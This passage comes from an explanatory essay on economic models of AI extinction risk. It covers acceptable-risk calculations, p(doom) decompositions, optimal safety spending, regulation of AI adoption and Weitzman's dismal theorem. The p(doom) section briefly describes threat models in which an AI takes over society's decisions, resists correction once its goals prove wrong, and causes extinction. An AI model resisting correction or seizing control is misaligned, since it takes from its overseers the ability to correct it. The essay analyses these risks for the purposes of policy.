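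Rich and poor people should also disagree about the risk, because the value of a year of life rises with consumption. With $\gamma$ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average would accept an annual risk of up to 4 percent for 10 percent growth, while someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8 percent. This assumes that AI raises both people's consumption at the same rate, which many of the wage models do not predict.

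### Infinite consumption or longer lives

Jones also considers a risk that people face only once, when they first adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year forever instead of 2 percent. With $\gamma$ at 2, total well-being per person alive today is

$$U = \frac{7}{R} - \frac{1}{R+g},$$

where $R$ is the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets $R$ at 2 percent, which includes a death rate of 1 percent. Without AI, $U$ is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI it is 341.7. People should therefore accept any risk up to 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

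An economic singularity that immediately made consumption infinite would remove the second term and raise $U$ to 350. The acceptable risk would be 7.1 percent, not much more than for 10 percent growth. If AI instead halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, $R$ would fall to 1.5 percent and the acceptable risk would rise to 29 percent. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are "in the same units". For people who are already rich, more consumption adds little compared with more years in which to enjoy it.

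| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If $\gamma$ is 1 or below, infinite consumption would be worth any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and gives it as a reason to prefer higher values of $\gamma$.

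The results for longer lives depend on whose lives count. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born, and keeps the birth rate fixed. Fewer deaths then make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, and $U$ rises because the population is larger. If births fell by as much as deaths, $R$ would stay at 2 percent, the longer lives would add nothing to $U$, and the acceptable risk would return to 4.9 percent.

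Someone who cared only about people alive today would weigh the risk differently, because a lower death rate would lengthen those people's lives. For such a person, $R$ is the discount rate plus the death rate. If they did not discount the future, they would accept a risk of up to 52 percent in exchange for 10 percent growth and a halving of the death rate.

Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers $R$ from 2 to 0.55 percent, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in $R$ raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. Nearly all of that rise comes from counting the extra people who exist because the population grows faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed,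 nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles everyone's life from 100 to 200 years. The acceptable risk is still very high, at 50 percent. A later section discusses whether a planner should count additional people as a benefit, which is a question in population ethics.

### A much more cautious answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar utility function and conclude that almost no risk is acceptable. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the chance that AI leads to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. They split it into four probabilities:

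- $p_1$, that transformative AI arrives;
- $p_2$, that it then takes over society's main decisions;
- $p_3$, that its goals conflict with human well-being from the start;
- $p_4$, that its goals are good at first but it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong.

Together these give

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2\,[\,p_3 + (1-p_3)\,p_4\,] .$$

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, p(doom) is 19 percent. If AI is certain to arrive, has an 80 percent chance of taking over, and has a 10 percent chance of each kind of bad goal, p(doom) is 15 percent. But the chance of a takeover that goes well is 6 percent in the first case and 65 percent in the second, so two people with similar p(doom) could have very different reasons to build AI. Growiec and Prettner chose such combinations to match public figures' estimates of p(doom), and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the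 four probabilities separately.

They also describe how a takeover could end in extinction even if the AI isn't hostile to people. The AI might pursue a goal that has nothing to do with them. Its idea of human well-being might leave out something essential, such as oxygen, or include something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. Growth might have side effects that build up until they are fatal. Or the AI might stop working after people had forgotten how to live without it.

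Growiec and Prettner then compare a world in which AI takes over and consumption grows 30 percent a year with one in which people stay in charge and it grows 1.75 percent. For their main results they set $\gamma$ at 1.5 and the discount rate at 3 percent:

- If extinction is certain to follow, AI is worth building only if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If the only risk is immediate extinction, it must be below 0.28 percent. (One passage prints 0.0028 percent, but the table and the discussion give 0.28.)
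- If the immediate risk is 0.003 percent but the AI might resist correction and cause extinction after 50 years, the chance of that must be below 1.2 percent.
- If the annual risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, AI is never worth building.

The figures of 196 years and 0.28 percent are two ways of stating the same judgement. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything that happens after 196 years makes up about 0.28 percent of the future's discounted value, so in both cases faster growth is worth giving up about that share of the value.

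That is far below the risks Jones finds acceptable, mainly because Growiec and Prettner put a much higher value on life. They set well-being to zero at the level of consumption people need to survive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times this subsistence level. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would cost less than a dollar a year. With $\gamma$ at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. The value of a statistical life for a 40-year-old with 40 years left would be almost $700 million, compared with the $10 million Jones takes from studies of what people pay for safety.

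The last column below keeps Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates but uses Jones's value for a year of life.

| γ | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | Acceptable immediate risk, Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

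Growiec and Prettner describe their conclusions as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices. They vary growth, discounting and risk aversion, but not the level of subsistence, which accounts for most of the difference between 0.28 and 16 percent. Someone might still believe that humanity's survival is worth far more than people's spending on their own safety implies. That would be a good reason to accept less risk, but it needs its own argument because it does not follow from a very low estimate of subsistence.

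They also calculate how much consumption society should give up to make AI safe, this time with $\gamma$ at 1. To remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever. Removing both a 1 percent immediate risk and a 1 percent risk of later failure would be worth about a quarter of consumption. If consumption grows 30 percent a year, these sacrifices are smaller than they sound, because growth would make up a loss of seven eighths in about seven years. These figures are the most that people should give up for complete safety. How much to spend on research that only reduces the risk depends on how well the research works. The next section covers another paper by Jones on that question.

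### Why growth might make the world safer

The main calculations in Jones and in Growiec and Prettner assume that a world without advanced AI faces no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) starts from a world already endangered by nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer new diseases. These dangers would remain even if the world stopped developing new technology. At a constant extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would have a 37 percent chance of surviving the next thousand years and almost no chance of surviving the next ten thousand.

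Suppose that the annual risk $\delta(A)$ depends only on the level of technology $A$. Total risk over all time is then

$$\int \delta(A)\,dt = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA .$$

The right-hand side adds up the risk at each level of technology, multiplied by the time society spends at that level. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level, which halves the total risk. If advanced technology never becomes safe, total risk is infinite and extinction is certain at any speed. So in this simple case, faster progress either lowers the risk of extinction or makes no difference.

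Growth might also help because richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner at first accepts the risks of new technology, then spends a growing share of output on reducing them. Risk rises and later falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if $\gamma$ is above one. Otherwise extra consumption stays so attractive that even the best policy does not reduce risk fast enough.

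In their simulation, the annual risk is now 0.1 percent and starts to fall in about 25 years, which gives humanity a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. A sudden jump in technology equal to ten years of growth raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because the jump removes only the risk people would have faced in those ten years. On these numbers, a safety measure that permanently cut the risk by a tenth would raise the chance of survival several times as much.

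Jones's results also change if AI makes the world safer. With $\gamma$ at 2, people should accept a 4.9 percent risk for 10 percent growth. If they faced an existing risk of 0.1 percent a year that successful AI would eliminate, they should accept a 9.6 percent risk. Growiec and Prettner also mention this possibility but point out that AI could just as well increase other dangers, for example by designing diseases.

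### When faster growth raises the risk

The argument for speed is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose the annual risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power $\zeta$. Doubling the speed multiplies the annual risk by $2^{\zeta}$ but halves the years of exposure. Total risk falls by 29 percent if $\zeta$ is 0.5, stays the same if $\zeta$ is 1, and doubles if $\zeta$ is 2. Jones's first model is equivalent to the case where $\zeta$ is 1, so total risk in that model depends on how far society takes the technology, not how fast.

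Good policy makes faster growth more likely to lower total risk, because people respond to a higher risk by spending more on safety. With the simulation's values, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as $\zeta$ is below 5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that this result depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as testing wastewater for new diseases. Protective equipment is different because it has to be bought for every laboratory.

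Speeding up only the dangerous technologies can also backfire. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety measures improve at a fixed pace regardless of progress in other technologies, and a large enough acceleration in those technologies makes extinction certain. This seems closer to the situation with AI than balanced acceleration, since AI companies can train more powerful systems before researchers have learned how to control the current ones. The case for economic growth in general is therefore not a case for faster AI development in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not claim otherwise, and they stress that growth makes people safer partly by bringing forward strict regulation.

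Critics question whether wealth would lead to safety at all. In Aschenbrenner's original paper, risk rose with consumption. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology, not consumption, probably drives the most worrying risks. The 2024 version makes risk depend on technology directly, which answers his objection. It does not answer a commenter in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, who argued that countries may develop dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered, however rich they are. More wealth would then pay for more weapons as well as more safety.

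In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but it doesn't settle whether AI development would be safest at a faster or slower pace than today's.

### Delay, competition and other disasters

Jones treats the risk as known and unaffected by waiting, though he notes that it could be best to delay AI until safety research has made it less dangerous. Under his model of a one-off risk, with $\gamma$ at 2, waiting ten years for 10 percent growth would be about as bad as a 1.6 percent chance of extinction. A 4 percent risk from AI now would be worth taking in this model, but waiting ten years would be better if it reduced the risk to less than 2.9 percent. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential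 Risk’*, a forum post that extends Jones's model, also looks at pauses. An error in its code came to light in August 2025, and the corrected code showed that pausing is best in some cases.

The models also include too few choices. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, AI could raise growth without taking over, but their calculations compare a takeover only with growth of 1.75 percent. They argue that slow human decisions would prevent a growth explosion, but a safer kind of AI might still bring growth of 5 percent, the top of Moll and Imas's baseline. In Jones's model, with $\gamma$ at 2, the risk worth taking to go from 5 to 10 percent growth is only 1.7 percent, about a third of the risk worth taking to go from 2 to 10 percent, because most of the benefit comes from the first few points of extra growth.

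No planner can currently stop AI everywhere. A company that expects its rivals to continue may think that stopping would give up its profits without making anyone safer, and every company can reason the same way. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks. The world could then take far more risk than is optimal in any of these models, even if everyone agreed on the value of $\gamma$.

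Finally, AI could go badly wrong without causing extinction. People could survive in conditions worse than death, or lose much but not all of what they value. Jones gives death a value of zero, and Growiec and Prettner treat permanent disempowerment the same way as extinction. In Jones's model with 10 percent growth, the acceptable risk is 4.9 percent. It would fall to 2.4 percent if the disaster were as bad as the successful outcome is good, and rise to 9.8 percent if survivors kept half the well-being of the successful outcome.

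## How much precaution do economic models recommend?

Economic models can justify spending far more on AI safety than governments and companies do now, even when they count only people alive today. But the case for spending more depends on how much it would lower the risk, which nobody knows. In these models, gradual adoption of AI is better when harms are permanent and come to light with time, while faster adoption is better when people can discover harms only by using AI and can then undo them. The models mostly leave out rival countries, which could undermine either policy.

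### From Covid to a safety budget

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by cutting back economic activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade or two is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones does not press the comparison, because the pandemic was short and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

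His second argument uses the value of a statistical life. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 20 years, people could spread this one-time sum over that period by paying roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. This is the most that removing the whole risk would be worth. How much society should actually spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

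### How well does the money work?

Jones's model makes the risk of extinction fall as spending rises. In slightly simplified notation, the risk is

$$p(S) = p_0\left[(1-m) + m(1-k)^S\right],$$

where $S$ is total safety spending, measured in years of GDP, and $p_0$ is the risk without any spending. Money can remove only a fraction $m$ of the risk, and one year's GDP would remove a fraction $k$ of that part. In the baseline, $p_0$ is 1 percent and both fractions are one half. Spending a whole year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1 to 0.75 percent, and no amount could lower it below 0.5 percent.

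Jones finds that if relative risk aversion is 2 and the danger arrives in ten years, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best amount of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent, where the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it.

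However, the baseline result fails a simple check. Spending a year's GDP would cost each person $85,000 and lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000 at $10 million per life. Yet the model recommends spending more than a year and a half's GDP in total. This happens because the March 2025 version calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending, but the cost from only one year of lost consumption. The last column below counts the cost in every year and changes nothing else.

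| Case (baseline values unless stated) | Best spending in Jones's model, share of GDP a year | With every year's cost counted |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| Counting future people equal in number to today's | 29.5% | 4.9% |
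| Money can remove all the risk, and a year's GDP removes 90% of it | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Risk of 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

In the corrected baseline, the first dollar of safety spending brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the optimal amount is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, or if spending reduces risk much more effectively than Jones assumes. In the survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At those levels, enormous budgets are still optimal in the corrected model. But the claim that a 1 percent risk justifies them does not hold with his baseline values. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers.

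A smaller budget is easier to defend. In slides from August 2025, Jones says that spending $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is about $300 a person, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 0.003 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. The baseline formula implies that it would lower the risk by less than half that much. But the formula describes spending on the scale of whole years of GDP, and the first research projects in a neglected field could easily reduce the risk by more than it implies.

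Extra spending on AI safety could also raise the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that many people who work on reducing AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. This could happen, for example, if some safety research also makes AI more powerful. None of Jones's cases allows for this, since the lowest effectiveness he considers is zero.

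### What governments spend on other catastrophes

Jones does not estimate current spending on AI safety, but he told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The forum post's title puts the shortfall at more than a thousandfold. Relative to 1 percent of American GDP, about $310 billion, that would imply current spending of less than $310 million a year. This is a rough guess and depends heavily on what counts as safety work.

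In *Existential AI risk*, her comment on Jones's NBER chapter, Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the risk. But she doubts that the value of a statistical life predicts what governments will pay to prevent extinction, and she uses asteroid defence as a test. By her estimate, an asteroid has a 2.4 in a million chance each year of destroying the United States or a large part of it. She guesses that American spending on asteroid defence, which she generously puts at $3 billion, has halved that risk. Over ten years this saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at a cost of about $750,000 each. Jones values a life at $7.5 million, which allows for a typical 40-year-old having fewer years left by the time the danger arrives. At $750,000 a life, optimal spending would be zero even in his uncorrected baseline model.

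This comparison is better evidence of what governments do than of what they should do. Low spending on asteroid defence could mean that people value preventing extinction at less than the combined value of the lives it would save. But Chevalier also suggests that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge, and in a 2023 survey 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's top priority. It is even harder to judge whether spending on AI risk is adequate, because nobody can measure the probability of an AI disaster the way astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit. Chevalier notes that American budgets for 2026 kept spending on asteroid defence while cutting spending on AI risk.

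The other discussion, Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), suggests climate change as a further comparison. The United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting climate change, although its probabilities are easier to estimate than those of AI risk and its disasters are easier to describe. Lashkari also questions the survey of AI researchers, because answers may depend on how a question is framed and critics accuse the organisers of writing questions from the viewpoint of people worried about extinction. If those criticisms are right, the 5 percent figure that would justify Jones's larger budgets may be too high.

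Lashkari's most important objection is that safety spending may not be separate from AI development. Jones's model takes AI's progress as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safe, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies develop AI. Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok*, writing that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. If he is right, the main sacrifice would be the growth people give up by waiting, and spending on safety research would achieve little by itself.

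### Counting only people alive now

Jones's main results give no weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, the philosophers Shulman and Thornley defend the same approach as a basis for government policy. Longtermists consider preventing extinction extraordinarily important because so many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument also implies that governments should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for small reductions in risk, a policy no democratic government could follow. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

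Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify spending billions of dollars to reduce the risk of catastrophe very slightly. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Lowering the chance that they all die by one in a million is therefore worth $3.4 billion, even without counting foreigners or future generations. If a government also counted future people, and expected a thousand of them for every person alive now, the same reduction would be worth $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of American GDP.

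Cost-benefit analysis therefore supports many inexpensive measures against catastrophe but limits the expensive ones. The corrected version of Jones's model illustrates this limit. When the risk is 1 percent, counting only people alive today does not justify giving up a year's GDP to reduce it by a quarter of a percentage point. Also counting an equal number of future people is enough to justify spending 4.9 percent of GDP a year. Shulman and Thornley's position is strongest for measures whose effects can be estimated, such as better vaccines. For AI, uncertainty about what safety spending achieves matters at least as much as the choice of which generations to count.

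### Waiting to learn

A government that doesn't know which safety research works might still slow the spread of AI until people understand its dangers. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this choice in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors, but nobody knows whether it will cause a disaster. Each year without one makes the technology look safer. If a disaster happens, only some sectors can return to the old technology, and the rest continue to suffer the damage.

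Each sector should switch when a year's gain from the new technology exceeds the expected cost of being trapped with it. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* gives a formula for the largest damage a sector can risk, which rests on a comparison of this kind:

$$1 - \frac{1}{Q} \;\ge\; h\left[\frac{D-1}{r-g} + \frac{1/Q}{r-g_0}\right].$$

The sector's output with the new technology is set to 1, and $Q$ is how many times more productive that technology is than the old one. The yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector is $h$, and $D$ is the yearly damage that would follow, as a multiple of output. The discount rate is $r$, and the two technologies improve at rates $g$ and $g_0$. The left side is the gain from switching, and the right side is the chance of being trapped times the value of everything the sector would then lose.

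Suppose the new technology is twice as productive as the old one and improves by 3 percent a year, while the old one improves by 2 percent, and $r$ is 5 percent. People think there is a 50 percent chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each year and a 50 percent chance of trapping the sector, so $h$ is 1.25 percent. A sector should then switch if the damage would be less than 1.47 times its output. After ten years without a disaster, people would lower the chance that the technology is dangerous to 38 percent. The new technology would also be 2.2 times as productive as the old one, so the limit would rise to 1.86. Safer sectors therefore adopt first, and more dangerous ones follow. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the best adoption path is typically convex, starting slowly and then speeding up.

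The formula also explains their most surprising result, that faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Raising $g$ from 3 to 4 percent lowers the initial limit from 1.47 to 1.23. Damage grows with the technology's productivity, so a sector that cannot switch away from a faster-improving technology faces faster-growing harm. The result holds only when damages are large and proportional to productivity.

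These results depend on irreversibility. If every sector could return to the old technology at once, $h$ would be zero and all of them should adopt the new one immediately. Some of AI's harms are probably reversible. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic program that makes mistakes, but it may have trouble doing so if it has stopped training doctors to work without one. Acemoglu's own growth forecast is small, but this argument does not require explosive growth, since the model applies to any technology that offers large gains and possible lasting harm.

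Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax on machine learning and limits on its use in particular sectors. A uniform tax would not be enough, because a rate high enough to deter adoption in the most dangerous sectors would also deter it where AI is harmless.

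### Learning by using

In that model, waiting is useful because evidence arrives even if few people use the technology. Gans (2025) questions this assumption in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. People may learn about some harms only by using AI widely, in which case delaying adoption also delays the learning. *Economic Policy*'s summary of the article, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples.

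A simple case shows why this can reverse the recommendation. Suppose AI's yearly harm and the chance of discovering that harm both rise in proportion to its use. Doubling its use then doubles the yearly harm but halves the average time until someone notices and stops it. The total harm before discovery is the same on average, but the productivity gains come sooner, so faster adoption is better.

The argument weakens if people cannot stop or undo the harm once they discover it, because twice as many schools and firms would then be stuck with the technology. Gans finds that the case for speed is stronger when adoption is reversible. The argument also weakens if a small trial teaches as much as universal use, since everyone outside the trial would face the risk without adding to what people know. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans accepts that AI's harms may be hard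 to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, which is much more cautious than adopting AI everywhere as fast as possible. The argument does not apply to extinction, because nobody would survive to use what they had learned.

### Testing, taxes and liability

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether a new algorithm can go straight to the public or must be tested in a sandbox, where only a limited group of people can use it. After the test, the regulator either releases the algorithm or withdraws it.

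Testing is worthwhile if the harm it might prevent is large and likely enough to justify its cost. Suppose an algorithm would bring benefits of $100 million but has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. Releasing it immediately is worth $50 million on average. A test that costs $10 million and always reveals the harm raises that to $85 million, because the regulator withdraws the algorithm if it is dangerous. If the chance of harm were only 0.5 percent, immediate release would be worth $95 million and testing first would be worth $89.5 million. With these figures, testing is better if the chance of harm is above about 1.1 percent.

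Economists usually address harm to others with a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the damage it causes. Guerreiro and colleagues find that such taxes fall short because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. In the example, suppose the true chance of harm is 20 percent but the developer believes it is 5 percent. The developer expects to pay only $50 million and releases the algorithm, although the expected harm is $200 million. The regulator could raise the tax to stop this developer, but a more pessimistic developer might then hold back an algorithm that was worth releasing.

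Making developers liable for harm has a similar weakness, because a company can lose no more than it owns. In a 2023 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither liability nor regulatory approval was enough by itself. Mandatory testing combined with liability gave the best result when testing was cheap, even if developers could not pay for all the harm they caused. Gans is more favourable to liability, finding in a paper on the direction of innovation that rules that apply after harm has occurred often work better than restrictions imposed beforehand. This may be true of faulty products, but it cannot be true of a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves nobody to sue.

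A sandbox also misses harms that appear only when millions of people use a system, including several of Gans's examples. If the chance of harm is 20 percent and the test detects only half of the dangerous algorithms, an algorithm that passes still has an 11 percent chance of being dangerous, and releasing it would lose $11 million on average. The regulator should then keep it off the market even though it passed, unless a limited release could reveal more.

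The table sets out the conditions behind each recommendation about pace.

| | Move faster when | Move slower when | Restrict AI when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Harms are small or reversible | Harms are large and lasting, and evidence arrives with time | Firms bear only part of the damage, especially in dangerous sectors |
| Gans | Only use reveals harms, and adoption is reversible | People can learn about harms before wide use | Small trials can reveal harms that would be hard to reverse |
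| Guerreiro and colleagues | The expected harm is too small to justify a test | A test would be informative and cheap | A test reveals serious harm |

These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because different uses of AI, such as translating text and designing viruses, could meet different conditions at the same time. The models disagree most about general-purpose systems, because a company releases the same system for both harmless and dangerous uses.

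### Rival countries and enforcement

All these policies need someone with the power to carry them out. In Jones's model, a single representative person decides how much to spend, and Chevalier points out that Jones does not say which institution would do this. Each country also has a reason to leave the cost to others. If a $100 billion programme lowered everyone's risk by 0.003 percentage points, the United States would roughly break even, counting only the benefit to its own citizens. A country with a tenth of the population and the same value of life would gain only about $10 billion, so it would prefer to wait for the United States to pay.

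Other countries' responses are a bigger problem for limits on AI development than for safety research. Other countries can benefit from American safety research without making it less useful. But if the United States slowed its own AI companies, Chevalier warns, other countries might respond by taking more risks, especially poorer ones with more to gain from immediate growth. The country that waits might still learn from its rivals' mistakes, but waiting would offer little protection against a disaster that crosses borders.

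The difficulty of withdrawing some models is another weakness of the two-stage policy. A regulator can order a company to switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Releasing a downloadable model is therefore close to irreversible, so Acemoglu and Lensman's reasons for waiting are stronger in that case.

Jones argues that AI companies do not account for the risks they impose on everyone else, and asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI, and use the money to subsidise safety research. Such a tax would also slow AI development, and chips are easier to count than algorithms. But if only one country taxed them, companies could build their data centres elsewhere.

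## Can expected-value reasoning handle unlikely catastrophes?

Expected-value reasoning can handle unlikely catastrophes if the worst outcome has a finite value. The conclusion then depends heavily on that value and on a probability that nobody can measure. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Climate economists found that this sum can be infinite. For extinction from AI, the sum is usually finite, but switching between defensible assumptions can change it more than a hundredfold.

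### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem. Roughly, the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite even if every severe outcome is very unlikely. This happens when utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and when the probability of a loss shrinks too slowly as the loss gets larger. Statisticians call the second condition a fat tail.

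The table shows how this works when relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, is 2. Each disaster leaves people with half as much consumption as the one above it, and halving today's consumption lowers utility by one unit.

| Consumption left | Loss of utility | Probability, fatter tail | Probability × loss | Probability, thinner tail | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.0100 | 1% | 0.0100 |
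| 1/4 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.0150 | 0.25% | 0.0075 |
| 1/8 | 7 | 0.25% | 0.0175 | 0.0625% | 0.0044 |
| 1/16 | 15 | 0.125% | 0.0188 | 0.0156% | 0.0023 |
| Sum if the rows continue forever | | | Infinite | | 0.027 |

With the fatter tail, the probability halves from each row to the next, but the loss slightly more than doubles. Each further row adds almost 0.02 to the expected loss, so the sum 0.0100 + 0.0150 + 0.0175 + … grows without limit. With the thinner tail, the probability falls to a quarter from each row to the next, and the sum settles at about 0.027.

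Weitzman argues that fat tails are hard to avoid because people have to learn about rare events from limited data. If an outcome follows a bell curve whose spread is known, a result five standard deviations below the average has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million. Someone who estimates the spread from ten observations must allow for the possibility that it is larger than it looks, which raises the chance to about 1 in 3,700. More data would help, but there are very few catastrophes to observe. In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has a fat tail of this kind, so people with any degree of risk aversion would give up an infinite amount today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption.

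He applied the theorem to global warming. Using 22 studies and a rough allowance for further feedback, he estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 percent chance that it would do so by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and thought this uncertainty strengthened the case for caution.

### Nordhaus's reply

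In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters but said the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) used a simpler model to show that a fat tail does not by itself make the expected loss infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below $c$ is proportional to $c^k$, the expected loss is infinite only when $\gamma$ is at least $1+k$. In the table above, the fatter tail has a $k$ of 1 and just meets this condition, while the thinner tail has a $k$ of 2 and does not.

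To estimate $k$, Nordhaus collected figures on output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe declines were fairly common, with output falling by more than half in 1.1 percent of ten-year periods. But declines quickly became rarer as their size increased, and $k$ was around 4.2 for all the disasters together. Even if $k$ were 3, the theorem would apply only if $\gamma$ were at least 4, which he considered higher than economists normally observe.

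This evidence is weaker than it looks. For declines of more than 70 percent, his estimate of $k$ was only about 2.4, so a $\gamma$ of 3.4 would be enough. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) reports that research in finance and macroeconomics puts $\gamma$ between 2 and 5 or higher. The data also come from countries that collapsed while the rest of the world carried on, so they cannot include human extinction.

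Nordhaus's objection to unlimited losses is stronger. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it will hit, but real societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. He also points out that no policy follows from the theorem. An infinite expected loss gives no reason to act if nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, and it cannot be used to rank two policies that both leave the loss infinite. AI makes the second problem worse because it might cause some catastrophes and prevent others. Building it and not building it could then both have infinite expected losses.

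### A finite price on extinction

Weitzman agreed that one can remove the infinity by assuming a lower limit to consumption, below which everyone dies, but he objected that the limit then determines the answer. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details, and this objection does not depend on the theorem.

In his finite version with $\gamma$ at 2, the largest share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability $q$ of catastrophe is

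$$w = \frac{qV}{1+qV},$$

where $V$ is the value of survival, as a multiple of a year's consumption per person. Weitzman took a $V$ of about 100 from ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life. He thought the right number for a whole civilisation was presumably much higher.

| Chance of catastrophe | V = 100 | V = 1,000 | V = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
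| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

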